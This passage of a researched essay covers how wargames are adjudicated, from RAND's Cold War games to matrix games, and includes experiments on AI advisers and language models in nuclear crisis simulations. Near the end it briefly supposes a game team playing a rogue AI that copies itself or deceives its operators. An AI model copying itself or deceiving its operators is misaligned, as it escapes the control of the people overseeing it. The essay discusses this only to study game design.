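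This game and its successor, Sigma II-64, now look prophetic. *Games Without Frontiers*, in the Harvard Political Review, recounts that the first game indicated the public would turn violently against a continuing campaign. In the second, the North Vietnamese team countered every American move despite heavy losses, and the players could find no plausible route to a military victory. According to the article, these insights never reached the administration because of organisational bias.

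The two games are weak evidence that free-form games can forecast events, because people remember them for having come true. Judging how well such games predict would also require counting the ones whose predictions were wrong.

### Levine against Schelling and Jones

While officials were playing the Sigma games, three men at RAND were arguing about whether such games produced any knowledge. Robert Levine doubted that they did, while William Jones and Thomas Schelling, an economist who later won the Nobel Prize, defended the games. They circulated drafts through RAND's internal mail in 1964, and Levine republished the exchange in 1991 as *Crisis Games 27 Years Later*. *More on Crisis Games* (2007), a second post on the gaming blog, quotes the main arguments.

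Levine complained that the scenarios were "ersatz history". A game set some years ahead has to invent the events in between, and he thought these inventions biased the results so much that the games weren't even a good source of hypotheses. Jones answered that a designer could start from the day's newspapers and add only the next few years' weapons. He wrote that the Arab-Israeli conflict and the quarrel between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus had gone on for some time and would probably continue, as both did. He granted that such games were far from perfect for deciding what forces and weapons to buy, but he could think of worse methods, such as refighting the last war. Starting from the newspapers works for existing disputes, but it helps much less with a crisis that the newspapers have never covered.

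Levine said the players were also "ersatz people", because they didn't share the characteristics of the leaders they imitated. Schelling's case for games avoids much of this objection. He thought a game needed at least two separate groups of decision-makers that couldn't see each other's plans, arguments or intelligence. Such groups will misread signals, issue dares and guess wrongly about what the other has already done. Neither a single analyst nor a team working together can produce a real misunderstanding. Two groups of Americans can, even if neither resembles the Soviet leadership. Their game can show how a signal might be misread, though not how Soviet leaders in particular would have read it.

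Schelling also thought games could show how obvious something is. A person who hides a face in a drawing can't judge how hard it is to find, because he put it there. He has to show the drawing to somebody else. Similarly, a government that intends a naval movement as a warning can't easily tell whether the warning is clear.

*Perception and misperception in gaming* (2010), a later post on the blog, gives an example from Jon Alterman, who played on the US team in a policy game with several separate teams. His team thought it had played well because by the third move its allies were doing what it had hoped. In the discussion afterwards, the allies explained that they had been following their own interests and that American actions had mostly got in the way. If everyone had sat at one table, someone would probably have pointed this out early in the game.

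Levine also worried that playing out one scenario would make it seem more likely than the scenarios nobody played. Schelling's argument doesn't remove that danger, but it holds even if the scenario is unlikely. He put the argument more sharply in a 1987 essay, quoted in *Thomas Schelling* (2020), a post on an economics blog. He wrote that a person, however rigorous his analysis, can't draw up "a list of the things that would never occur to him". Other players can surprise him with one of those things, and a single surprise shows that his analysis was incomplete.

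How much a surprise in a game proves depends on who produced it. When another team misreads a signal, the surprise comes from something people actually did. A control team's ruling that the Polish army fights shows only what the control team thinks, which an analyst could have learned more easily by asking.

Finally, Levine feared that people would treat game results as evidence. He wrote that if a result is worded so that it could be read as a confirmed policy conclusion, "there is a substantial chance that it ...". Goldhamer and Speier wrote of testing a strategy before it is tested in history, which could be read as a claim that games can confirm policy conclusions.

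### The seminar game

The facilitator of a seminar game presents a situation to a group, usually in one room, and the participants say what they would do and discuss each other's answers. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) groups most tabletop exercises with the political-military games that grew out of the social scientists' work at RAND. In both, players may propose anything possible in real life. In a seminar game, however, the facilitator needs to rule on the result only if what happens next depends on it.

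Seminar games often leave out the umpires who ruled on players' moves at RAND. In HAIWIRE, for example, a tabletop exercise about AI system failures, participants draw an incident at random, say how they would respond, and then draw further developments. These random draws serve the same purpose as RAND's Committee on Nature.

The format is popular partly because it takes little time. A small group can finish HAIWIRE in as little as twenty minutes, and busy officials are more willing to give up an afternoon than a month. It also lets players argue about the issues the game raises. Goldhamer valued this highly and wanted his game to go slowly to allow for it. RAND still uses guided discussion, for instance in its Day After AGI exercises on highly capable AI.

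Schelling would not have called most of these events games, because everyone hears everyone else's reasoning. A seminar game can bring out objections and show officials which of their plans conflict. But it can't easily produce the kind of mistake Alterman's team made, and Schelling played games mainly to produce such mistakes.

### Counting nuclear use in the archives

In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) used declassified records of these games to study why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945, a question the organisers had not set out to answer. Emery reports that the study covers 26 political-military games from 1958 to 1972, with diplomats, officers and civilian strategists among the players. Pauly looked at whether the players used nuclear weapons and how they explained the choice.

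Players used nuclear weapons in only two of the 26 games. They were reluctant even when a nuclear strike would have helped them militarily, and even against opponents who had no nuclear weapons. Fear of retaliation was a common reason. Where it didn't apply, players worried about their reputation or thought that conventional weapons would work better. They rarely said that a nuclear strike would be immoral. Members of the strategic elite were more reluctant than other players.

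The teams' reasons for their decisions are probably more informative than the count. A free game makes teams argue for what they decide, often on paper, so a historian can see which considerations came up and which didn't. The players also seem to have taken the games seriously: 50 of 77 participants in games at MIT described their emotional involvement as "extreme" or "intense".

The number of games that end in nuclear use depends on the umpires as well as the players. When players in the MIT games did use nuclear weapons, US troops were facing a serious defeat, and the participants regretted the decision afterwards. In a free game, the control team writes or at least approves that defeat, and may help to produce nuclear use if it puts the players in a desperate enough position. It could also bias the game the other way, since a control team with two more days to fill has good reason to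 avoid a nuclear exchange that would end the game.

Two in 26 should therefore not be read as the chance that a real crisis goes nuclear. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, notes that the historical answer to the question in Pauly's title is an almost unqualified no, and the games' results are consistent with that. But the games had different scenarios, players and control teams, and hardly anyone replayed one from the same starting point, so nobody can separate what the officials believed from what the umpires arranged.

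Critics had long complained that free games are unscientific because nobody can replicate them. Shubik and Brewer (1971), in *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*, report this argument alongside the opposite complaint that rigid games don't let players explore a path the designer left out. They proposed a compromise in which one person plays against a computer under partly fixed rules. Niblack and Kanter (1990), in *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, describe another approach that RAND tried that year. They kept the superpower crisis, recorded the play for later analysis, and designed the game so that they could change one important variable and run it again.

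## Fixed rules and controlled comparisons in modern games

A free-form game is hard to repeat because the next umpire may rule differently on the same move. Some designers who want to compare games therefore write down the rules and play the same few scenarios many times, looking for results that recur. Others show every group the same events, change one feature of the situation for some groups, and compare the groups' decisions. The repeated games are mostly military and need a ruling on every shot, while many of the comparisons are policy games that need no rulings.

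### Halsey Alfa

Halsey Alfa is a group of students and faculty at the Naval War College who have been gaming a war with China in the Pacific since 2003. A sister group, Halsey Bravo, does the same for Iran. LaVopa, a naval officer who spent nearly two years in the programme, reports in *Building Warfighting Competence* a pace of three ten-week games a year and a total of more than a hundred games for both groups.

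The American side (Blue) and the Chinese side (Red) may each try any plan that their real forces could carry out, which seems to be what "free play" means in the U.S. Naval War College's *Halsey Alfa Group*. Adjudication, however, follows a set procedure. Teams write orders and mark their movements on a digital map. The umpires then follow each attack through the steps it needs to succeed: finding the target, fixing its position, tracking it, aiming, firing and checking the damage. They assess every shot, individually or in batches, with tables that are mostly Excel spreadsheets.

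Both teams can open these spreadsheets, so Red can look up its chances before an attack and Blue can check afterwards that the umpires read the right row. At the forum that Burns and colleagues recorded, Craig Koerner, the group's technical director, said the numbers come from tests, exercises, intelligence, real operations, Pentagon campaign studies and a book of combat assessments derived from the group's own earlier games. Reusing old assessments saves work and keeps rulings consistent, but an old misjudgement can then be mistaken for data in a new game.

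Koerner calls the method semi-rigid. Hanley (2017), in *Planning for the Kamikazes*, describes it as a mixture of standard calculations and free judgement, so an umpire can still rule on what the tables don't cover.

### What keeps coming back

The group repeatedly plays two or three baseline scenarios, all set only a few years ahead. LaVopa gives the horizon as two years. The short horizon stops players from assuming that a promised new weapon will arrive on time.

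Hanley drew games 10 to 19 as a tree, with a branch for each plan. In these games Blue knew Red's general plan for the campaign but not the tactical details. Blue tried its own plan against it, and both sides then adjusted the details from game to game. In some Halsey games the two sides took turns seeing each other's plan and improving their own until they reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing its plan alone.

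Games 10 to 14 examined one Red plan, games 15 to 17 another, and game 19 a third; game 18 was about a different war. A different Blue plan did best against each Red plan. As long as each side's general plan stayed the same, changing the details didn't alter the campaign's overall result. Playing five games on the first Red plan also made it unlikely that one lucky roll determined the findings about it.

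Repeating a game doesn't correct errors in the group's tables, though. Suppose a table gives each missile in a salvo of ten a one-in-five chance of getting through a ship's defences. If the missiles succeed or fail independently, at least one will hit in 89 per cent of attacks. If the true chance is one in fifty, the figure should be 18 per cent. A hundred games with the wrong table would consistently overstate how often ships are hit.

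LaVopa reports that aircraft carriers, defences that shoot down missiles, and tactical aircraft based within 2,000 nautical miles of the fighting became less useful in the games over the years. Weapons that can penetrate defences and passive protection against missiles became more useful. He dates the turning point to the mid-2010s and attributes it to advances in Chinese missiles. He adds that officers at more than 25 briefings could find no fault in the analysis, but this is a fairly weak test because they couldn't rerun the games at a briefing. People with access to the spreadsheets, however, can find the missile figures behind the trend and argue about them. LaVopa also warns that one biased viewpoint can affect a whole game, including its rulings.

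The games also leave out much of the politics. At the start of each one, the country under attack could give in or resist, and the United States could wait or join the war. The group explored some of these branches, but in Hanley's study the country always resisted and the United States always came to its aid. The results therefore describe how a war might go once the United States has joined, but they can't be used to predict whether it would join.

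### Global 14B: a room of experts

The college's Global 14B game, which averaged 683 orders per move, relied on experts instead of open tables. Players submitted orders through a system that worked like email with maps. In the college's large games, the umpires usually sit together, sometimes grouped by type of warfare or by region. Sorting and sequencing the orders can take a third of the adjudication time. On a day with two moves, that would leave about 80 minutes for the rest of each move's adjudication, or seven seconds per order if one person handled them all in turn.

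The umpires divide the work and look for a plausible overall story instead of settling each order separately. They tell each team only what its command would know. Players often object because the result conflicts with what they expected and they can't see the rest of the situation. Pellegrino, the college's lead adjudicator, calls these quarrels "SME-on-SME violence" (an SME is a subject matter expert). Unlike Halsey players, the teams can't appeal to an open table, and another group of umpires would struggle to reproduce hundreds of quick judgements even with a full list of the orders.

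Later Global games used more calculation. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk's *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* describes Global 21, which had more than 700 participants over nine 20-hour days and centred adjudication on computer models. But models also take time. DVIDS, the US military's news service, reported that a small team of Navy analysts supplying calculations for a five-day Global game worked at a frantic pace to evaluate 30 to 40 situations. That is far fewer than the number of orders in a single move of Global 14B.

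### Changing one thing

Repeated play shows what tends to happen under one set of rules. To find out what difference one factor makes, a designer also needs a comparison without it. In a game at the Naval Postgraduate School, students played as two Blue teams at once, one with a set of capabilities called Undersea Constellation and one without. With only one team in each condition, however, any difference in the results might come from the players rather than the capabilities.

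Experimental wargames use many groups and assign them at random. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) explains the approach for AI in nuclear crises. Researchers simplify the game so that they can run it dozens or hundreds of times, and vary one feature, such as whether the players have an AI adviser. If the groups are large enough, random assignment spreads cautious and aggressive people about evenly between them, so a clear difference in their decisions probably comes from the feature the researchers changed.

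### The CSIS games on a rival's AI

In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran two exercises to test whether uncertainty about a rival's AI makes a crisis more dangerous. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They all played Green State, a nuclear power. Its ally, Orange State, has a maritime dispute with Purple State, which also has nuclear weapons. CSIS invented the countries so that players would rely less on their opinions of the United States and China.

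CSIS assigned the players at random to two treatments and put them in separate rooms. Their briefings differed in one intelligence estimate. One group learned how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and decision-making. The other knew that Purple had such systems but not how it used them. Neither knew that CSIS had written Purple's moves in advance and that Purple would escalate in every round, whatever Green did. (CSIS calls this a 1.5-sided game, but by the Naval War College's definitions it is closer to a single-sided one.)

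In the first round, each player chose three responses to the dispute from a menu of 24. The menu had six options each for diplomatic, informational, military and economic responses, graded by how escalatory they were. In the second round, Purple fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange State, and four Green advisers died. In the third, Purple struck Green's own satellites, early-warning radars and bomber bases, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. In the second and third rounds, players chose a military response and decided which part of Purple's military network to attack, such as its sensors, communications or weapons. They also rated the risk of nuclear escalation from 1 to 6.

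CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups on most measures. Both used a similar mix of diplomatic, economic and other responses, applied about as much pressure in the first round, preferred similar targets and gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk. But they differed in the third round, when players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes and those who didn't chose heavier but still non-nuclear ones. In discussion, players in the second group argued that a hard blow would make up for their lack of good intelligence and end the crisis.

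CSIS concluded that different levels of AI capability had no observable effect on strategy, and even that AI "does not pose risks on its own". The design can't support either claim, because both groups faced a rival with AI and only their information about it differed. A study of 29 people is also too small to detect many real effects. CSIS acknowledges that the study needs more players and more treatments, including one where the rival has no AI.

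The third-round difference fits the design better, but it could still be due to chance, because CSIS compared several measures and each extra comparison makes a chance difference more likely. The players in each room also heard one another, so one persuasive person could have moved a whole group towards heavier strikes.

### A misfire that no team could avoid

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports on a larger experiment by researchers at Stanford and Hoover, in which 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised the US president during a confrontation between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the first move, each team recommended when American forces should fire and how they should use a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers varied both the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training between high and low.

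In the second move, every team, including those that had advised against using the weapon, learned that the president had used it and that it had misfired, causing casualties among the Chinese militia. The researchers then varied China's reaction, so that some teams faced a China that wanted to escalate and others faced one that wanted to keep things as they were.

China's reaction affected what the experts chose, but the researchers detected no effect from the weapon's accuracy or the crew's training. That lack of effect would be worrying if confirmed, because a sensible adviser should be more careful with an inaccurate weapon. The experiment had about 24 teams on each side of the comparison, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

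The researchers were measuring teams' decisions, so nobody had to rule on whether a plan would have worked. A ruling would have damaged the comparison. If an umpire had let the first move play out, teams that refused to use the weapon would never have faced a misfire, and only the bolder teams would have reached the second crisis, each in a slightly different form. The researchers gave cautious and bold teams the same problem by having the president ignore their advice. Teams that chose aggressive actions in the first move chose them again in the second 94 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for teams that had chosen to de-escalate.

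A live opponent makes controlled comparisons harder. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a game, adapted from a Stanford design, that George Mason University hosted in December 2023. A human team and a generative AI each played the US National Security Council, and a human China team responded to each separately. A live China team is more realistic than a scripted one, but after the first exchange the two councils no longer faced the same crisis. If the AI's later choices were more aggressive than the humans', the China team's responses might have caused the difference.

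### What a constant situation costs

The drawback of a script is that players' actions have no consequences. *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) treats this as part of a "wargamer's trilemma", in which a designer has to balance analytical usefulness, realism and player engagement against one another. One of its examples is the International Crisis War Game, a three-hour game for experts about cyberattacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons. The rival follows a script, and nothing players do in the first round changes the second. This makes the data easy to compare, but players who realise it may stop taking their decisions seriously.

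In Island Intercept, a game about cyber operations in a conflict over Taiwan, live teams play the United States and China, and an umpire rolls dice to settle their moves. Players hold cards that describe their cyber capabilities and each one's likelihood of success. They have to live with the results, which makes the game more engaging. But a player who picks the card with the best odds is partly responding to the designer's estimate, as the players in RAND's mathematical game may have done when they struck first with hydrogen bombs. Reddie and colleagues think that combining the game with a survey experiment, as its designers do, solves much of this problem.

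Invented countries don't fully solve the problem of realism either. In SIGNAL, a nuclear escalation game that some of the same researchers built, players treated a large country at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, although neither was labeled as such.

### Few runs and no controls

Many games that organisers call analytic are neither repeated nor controlled. League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, write in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) that most of those they reviewed had not adequately assessed statistical significance, allowed for errors and biases, or run enough control games. They attribute this to the difficulty of controlling games with human players rather than to carelessness. Players differ in background and daily mood, umpires also differ, and people who come to a game want to act even when a real government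 would wait. Accounting for all of this would take more games with human players than even a well-funded programme could run.

Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, all of the Naval War College, had already rejected this standard in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (2025). They say that holding wargames to it is like criticising a historian for not using regression analysis. They think the value of a wargame lies in what people do when the unexpected happens, for instance when a carrier sinks. They also warn that players may accept a computer model's result without question, or play to beat the model instead of the enemy. They don't reject look-up tables, and their college uses ones with probabilities that experts have agreed on in advance. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, likewise argue that much of the value of a game played once or twice lies in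 how and why players make their decisions, which the discussion afterwards brings out.

One game can show that a team ignored a warning because it distrusted the source, which may be a possibility nobody had considered. But it can't show that officials tend to ignore such warnings, or that a new hotline would make them listen. Those are claims about frequency and cause, and whatever the method is called, supporting them requires repeated games and a comparison.

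Hanley proposes a more modest test of rigour. A game passes if another group could replay it, even if different players and dice would produce different results. A replay requires a record of the orders, the rulings, what each side knew and the options it rejected. The rejected options are also useful in themselves, as when Red turned down a move in Halsey's game 15 and then made it in game 16.

League and Dawson propose using AI players to overcome the shortage of runs. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of language models in simulated nuclear crises, Kenneth Payne also notes that models can play thousands of games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of Payne's games. In League and Dawson's trial, two nuclear powers with a border dispute found ways to avoid war, even after the researchers gave one of them new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear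 weapons only when the researchers told the country with the new weapons to settle the dispute on its own terms.

League and Dawson played each version only a few times, so they can't tell what caused the change. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Players could write any move instead of picking from a menu, and at first they had no set goals. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying only these two features. If either feature affects escalation, some of the escalation in earlier studies came from the rules of the game and not from the models.

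Repeating a game between language models doesn't make it evidence about people. Every copy of a model has the same biases, so a thousand runs only measure those biases more precisely. Lamparth and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate whole teams of experts, and found no significant difference in the teams' choices when all the players were described as "strict pacifists" or as "aggressive sociopaths". Newer models may follow such descriptions better. Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models provide evidence about models, not people. League and Dawson largely agree, but think this evidence is useful if models are going to advise governments.

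### What the tables leave out

Even after two decades of Halsey games, the tables work best for weapons. Koerner said that the results of physical attacks are relatively easy to evaluate, but the effects of surveillance and human limitations are harder. For example, a headquarters might be so busy that it misses a vulnerable enemy unit, and he said "we really don't know" how often that would happen.

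A lost satellite network raises a similar problem. Physics determines which ships lose their communications and which sensors can still see a target, and Compton and colleagues think computer models suit that part of the job. Predicting what a captain does after losing contact is much harder, since one might wait for orders and another might attack on old information. If a player commands the ship, the umpire can withhold the information and see what the player does. But a large game has hundreds of ships that nobody plays, and the umpire has to guess what each captain would do.

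Umpires also lack tables for the effects of information operations on public opinion. When a message is meant to influence another team, Burns and colleagues suggest surveying that team instead of ruling on whether the message worked. The answers are evidence about the players, although the questions may give them ideas they wouldn't otherwise have had. The public isn't taking part in the game, so the umpire still has to decide how it reacts to a fake video or a leaked document.

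Designers can write rules for some intangibles, such as deception, if they invent a scale. For a game called Ender's Rise, the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory created a "Q-score" to rate how well Red understood where Blue's forces were and what they were doing. Red had to state what it was attacking and where it was aiming, and the umpires used the score to work out the result for each target. Blue could therefore benefit from hiding or deceiving Red, which would not have been possible with only a table of missile hits. The score makes rulings on deception more consistent, but designers can't get its values from range tests as they can for a missile.

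## Matrix games and the REAIM war game on military AI

When no table covers an action, the umpire can let the players argue about it in a matrix game instead of ruling on it alone. Chris Engle invented the format in 1988. ShadowBox Training's *Matrix Games* describes him as a clinical social worker at Indiana University who wanted a wargame that used words instead of numbers.

He developed the idea in *The Nugget*, a magazine for British hobbyists. Wargaming Miscellany, the blog of a man who ran some of the first matrix games in Britain, quotes the July 1988 article. In the quoted description, which doesn't mention dice, two players each give a logical account of how an event turns out and then argue over which is better. If they can't settle it quickly, the referee decides.

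The "matrix" was originally a set of key words. Early players had a pack of 54 cue cards to help them build arguments, but two British hobbyists who ran a game at a conference in 1991 found that players could do without the cards after a couple of turns. Engle now uses "matrix" to mean the scenario, with its maps, characters and central problem.

### How a turn runs

A player's argument traditionally consists of an action, the result the player wants, and three reasons why it should work. Balagan's *Proposed Argument Format for Engle Matrix Games*, from a wargaming website, gives an example from a game about the Austerlitz campaign, in which a commander reinforces a city's defences to make it harder to attack. His reasons are that the population supports him, that the enemy is threatening to attack at any moment, and that he knows engineering.

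Once the other players have objected and somebody has set the odds and rolled the die, a successful action becomes a fact in the game world that players can cite in later arguments. Mitchard and Ng (2010), in *Composing Effective Environments for Concept Exploration in a Multi-Agency Context*, don't let anyone reverse such a fact without undoing everything that followed from it. If a commander has built walls, an enemy can still shell them but can't argue that they were never built. Mitchard and Ng ran these games for Australia's defence science organisation and had players write down which earlier facts supported each argument, so that an analyst could trace a result back through the game.

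Players can argue about things their role doesn't control. Mouat (2020), in *Practical Advice on Matrix Games*, gives the example of a player who can't command an opponent's troops but can argue that their morale is low because nobody has paid them for months. Mouat, a British Army major who has run matrix games since 1988, makes an exception for other players' decisions, so a player who wants another to accept a deal should negotiate with them between turns.

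*Save Gordon!*, one of Engle's early games, is about the British in the Sudan in the 1880s. In one run, a player on the Sudanese side argued that the defeat of a Home Rule Bill had brought down the government in London and that the new government had ordered a withdrawal. A designer would probably never write a rule linking Irish home rule to the Sudan, but the umpire took the argument seriously because it was historically possible. The British players defeated it with counter-arguments, but in that game a counter-argument used up a player's own argument for the turn, so the failed action still delayed the British.

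Each role normally takes one action per turn. Mouat likes this limit because players have to decide what matters most to them. He recommends turns of about half an hour, and at least six of them so that players have to deal with the results of their earlier decisions.

In Mouat's games, a sensible argument succeeds automatically if nobody challenges it. This keeps the game moving, but a player's confident claim about a subject nobody else in the room understands becomes a fact in the game without anyone checking it.

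### Ways to turn arguments into results

In the oldest version of Engle's rules, players make competing arguments about what happens next. Each player rolls for their own argument and drops out after a failed roll, and the last argument left is what happens. Suppose a government argues that a port strike collapses, with a 70 per cent chance of passing each roll, while the union argues that the strike spreads to the railways, with a 50 per cent chance. In any round, the government alone passes 35 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.5) and the union alone 15 per cent (0.5 × 0.3). If they roll again whenever both pass or both fail, the government wins 35 out of every 50 contests, or 70 per cent. The outcome is always something a player has proposed and explained, whereas in versions where a player simply succeeds or fails, the umpire may have to invent what a failure looks like.

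An umpire can also hear both sides and then set the odds or announce the result. Mouat thinks this works well when the players know little about the subject, because the umpire can keep the results in line with research or steer the game towards a useful lesson. But players may start to feel that the umpire has scripted the game. Mouat would bring in a panel of experts only for technical questions, such as whether a cyberattack is possible. He cites studies in which role-play predicted people's decisions in conflicts better than experts did. Those studies support using role-play, but they don't show that players are good at judging the odds of each other's actions.

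Hobby games often count the reasons for and against. A player rolls two six-sided dice and needs 7 or more, a 58 per cent chance. Each strong reason in favour adds 1 to the roll, and each one against subtracts 1. One more reason for than against raises the chance to 72 per cent, two more to 83 per cent, and three more to 92 per cent. Players therefore have an incentive to give as many reasons as they can, and Mouat has often seen them restate one that the facilitator has already accepted. He lets the facilitator count a compelling reason as two, and two or three weak ones as one. The facilitator is then judging the odds again, even though the method looks like simple counting.

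For policy and analytical games, Mouat now prefers group estimates. After the arguments, everyone picks a card with a probability on it, without discussion, and all the cards are revealed at once. The facilitator takes the most common value or the middle one and rolls percentage dice. Mouat prefers these to the average because they're quicker to find, but the results can differ widely. If nine people show 30, 30, 30, 50, 50, 70, 70, 90 and 90 per cent, the most common value is 30, the middle value is 50, and the average is about 57. For an analyst, the spread is probably more useful than any of these numbers, because it shows that the group has no shared view.

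Some people refuse to roll dice because they associate them with children's games. Mouat thinks they're mistaken, since the dice only represent a risk that the arguments have already brought out, but he keeps other methods ready in case a senior participant won't roll. The group can talk until it reaches a consensus, although this can take a long time and may never happen. It can also vote "agree", "disagree" or "not sure". When an action wins narrowly, Mouat treats it as having only a marginal effect if many people are unsure. If almost nobody is unsure, he treats it as divisive, and other players can exploit the backlash in a later turn.

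Like other rulings made without dice, though, a vote excludes unlikely outcomes, because an action that everyone gives a 20 per cent chance of succeeding fails every time.

Rolling dice also makes people state their odds as a number. In *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*, Mouat (2025) points out that English has no adjective that most people take to mean a 30 per cent chance. When someone calls an outcome "definite" or "impossible", he asks for the percentage.

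### The REAIM war game

On 15 and 16 February 2023, the Netherlands hosted a summit in The Hague on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), organised with South Korea. The summit aimed to agree on an international agenda for military AI, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Diverse programme international summit on artificial intelligence* (2023). The Dutch foreign and defence ministries also commissioned a war game for students. Its designers, de Nooijer and Stolk, wanted players to understand what AI can and can't do for armed forces in the near future, and to think about the effects of using it (*REAIM War Game*).

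The students play eight factions in an invented world. Korbash and Idaska are rival states, and Schiller and ALGOR are competing companies. The others are an international aid and campaigning organisation, a drug cartel, an Arctic liberation movement and a group of hackers. Each faction has a secret goal. They compete on three boards representing the city-state of Sago, the Arctic region of New Guigo, and cyberspace. According to Stolk and de Nooijer's *REAIM* (2023), the game needs 24 to about 50 players and at least four hours. It has three turns of 6 to 12 months each, with a jump of three to five years after each turn, so players see about a decade of change in AI.

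The designers used several methods of adjudication. Players argue about most orders, AI research follows a fixed formula, and fights combine an argument with a table.

### An argued order

On the Sago and New Guigo boards, a team announces an order and explains why it should work. The other teams then argue for or against it. The facilitator, who umpires that board, sets the chance of success in steps of 10 per cent, and the team rolls a ten-sided die. The order succeeds if the roll is equal to or lower than the target number. The 0 on the die counts as 10, the worst roll.

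Suppose that in the second turn Korbash sends drones over New Guigo to find the liberation movement's fighters, who have been sabotaging a pipeline. Korbash has fitted the drones with biosensors, a level II AI capability that detects people and animals by their breath, body heat and tiny vibrations. The aid organisation objects that it has staff in the area and that biosensors can't tell one person from another, which requires level III. The facilitator gives the action a 60 per cent chance of success, so the target is 6.

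If Korbash rolls a 3, the drones find the fighters. The roll is three below the target, so the facilitator may add a benefit, such as the location of a weapons store. If it rolls an 8, the drones fail, and the facilitator may add a minor problem, such as a day spent following a herd of reindeer. The facilitator chooses these side effects, which are larger or more likely the further the roll is from the target.

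If the team rolls a 0, it rolls again, and a 6, 7, 8, 9 or 0 on the second roll is a "critical miss", which is much worse than an ordinary failure. The facilitator might rule that the drones mistook the aid workers for fighters and guided a missile to their camp. The chance of a critical miss is 1/10 × 5/10, or 5 per cent. Overall, Korbash's order has a 60 per cent chance of success, a 35 per cent chance of ordinary failure and a 5 per cent chance of a critical miss.

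If every team uses all its orders, a full game has 102 of them, and about five should end in a critical miss. Each order has a 5 per cent chance of a critical miss, whether a team lets an AI choose its own targets or sends a platoon on foot. Better arguments reduce only the chance of an ordinary failure, so when an order has a 90 per cent chance of success, half of its failures are critical misses. Students could still learn that greater autonomy brings greater danger, but only from the arguments or the facilitator's stories, because the dice don't reflect it.

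The game limits what players can claim in an argument. They write each unit's AI capabilities on the back of its card and must turn the card over to use one in an argument. A persuasive player therefore can't invent a capability on the spot, and a team that uses one reveals it to its rivals.

In cyberspace, teams instead submit written orders, which the facilitator announces without saying who gave them. The players discuss each order before the facilitator rolls the die. The anonymity makes it harder for players to judge an order by its source, although a critical miss may expose the team behind it.

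### A research project

Only states and companies can research new AI capabilities. The team pays for the project, and a member of Game Control, the central umpire team, sets the chance of success between 40 and 80 per cent, with no argument about the outcome. Each other faction that already has the capability adds 10 percentage points to that chance. A joint project adds another 10, however many partners it has.

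Suppose biosensors start at 50 per cent and Idaska wants them. Korbash already has them, which adds 10 points, and ALGOR joins the project, which adds another 10. Idaska's chance is then 70 per cent, so the project succeeds on a roll of 7 or less. If two more factions already had biosensors, the sum would be 90 per cent, but the rules cap it at 80.

In these rules' model of AI progress, catching up is easier than leading, cooperation helps, and no project is certain to succeed. Teams have to develop the three levels of each capability in order, and they can't reach level II before the second turn or level III before the third. Research projects have no side effects or critical misses, so a failed project wastes a laboratory's money without causing an accident.

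Because the formula is public, a critic can object to any of this. But during the game, a team with a good argument that AI research will go faster can't use it to improve its odds. The capability cards have the same drawback, and one is already out of date. It describes the second level of language ability, "GPT 5", as weak in common sense, explanations and creativity, and players can't develop it until after the first jump of three to five years. OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, two and a half years after the summit.

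### A fight

When units fight, the players argue and the facilitator sets a target, as with any other order. A table then converts the gap between the roll and the target into a result. With a target of 6, the possible results are:

| Roll | Result | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | Defender destroyed | 30% |
| 4 | Defender out of action until the next turn | 10% |
| 5 | Defender retreats | 10% |
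| 6 | Stalemate | 10% |
| 7 | Attacker retreats | 10% |
| 8 | Attacker out of action until the next turn | 10% |
| 9 or 0 | Attacker destroyed | 20% |

A target number of 6 would give an ordinary order a 60 per cent chance of success. In a fight, an attack with the same target number removes or drives back the defender only 50 per cent of the time, because a roll of exactly 6 leaves both sides where they were. Even with a target number of 10, a roll of 0 produces a stalemate. The rule for critical misses also applies, so 5 per cent of attacks cause a further mishap.

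The facilitator can't soften the result after seeing the roll. Similarly, Meckel's umpire in 1873 chose the odds before he threw the dice. But if the facilitator finds the attacker's arguments slightly better and sets the target at 7, the chance of destroying the defender rises from 30 to 40 per cent, and the attacker's own chance of destruction falls from 20 to 10 per cent. The table makes fights consistent once the facilitator has chosen a target, but the rules don't ensure that two facilitators would choose the same one.

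At the end of each turn, Game Control and the facilitators judge how events have changed each society's stability and how much the local population supports each faction. If nothing has affected a society's stability, a written rule moves it halfway back towards normal.

### Military AI, but no loss of control

The REAIM game taught students about military AI but did not simulate people losing control of an AI. An AI capability is a tool that a faction owns and can always choose not to use. De Nooijer and Stolk include a scale of autonomy that goes up to "human optional", but players decide how much autonomy to give each unit and argue about whether it can manage on its own. A critical miss may include a fatal error by an AI, but that would be an accident, and the faction would still own and control the AI in the next turn.

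No team plays an AI with goals of its own, though a matrix game could easily include one. Mouat's list of possible roles includes an earthquake. In a business exercise that ShadowBox Training ran for a manufacturer, some players played the staff, and others tried to make things go wrong as Murphy's Law and "Supply-Chain Gremlins". A designer could likewise have a team play a rogue AI. The players would have to argue about whether it can copy itself or deceive its operators, and the odds would reflect what the people in the room believed.

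### When argument works best

Jeremy Sepinsky designs wargames at CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy and other parts of the Pentagon. In a talk that Burns and colleagues summarise, he listed the conditions in which matrix-style games are most useful:

- The game has few players.
- Everyone needs to see how the umpires reach their rulings.
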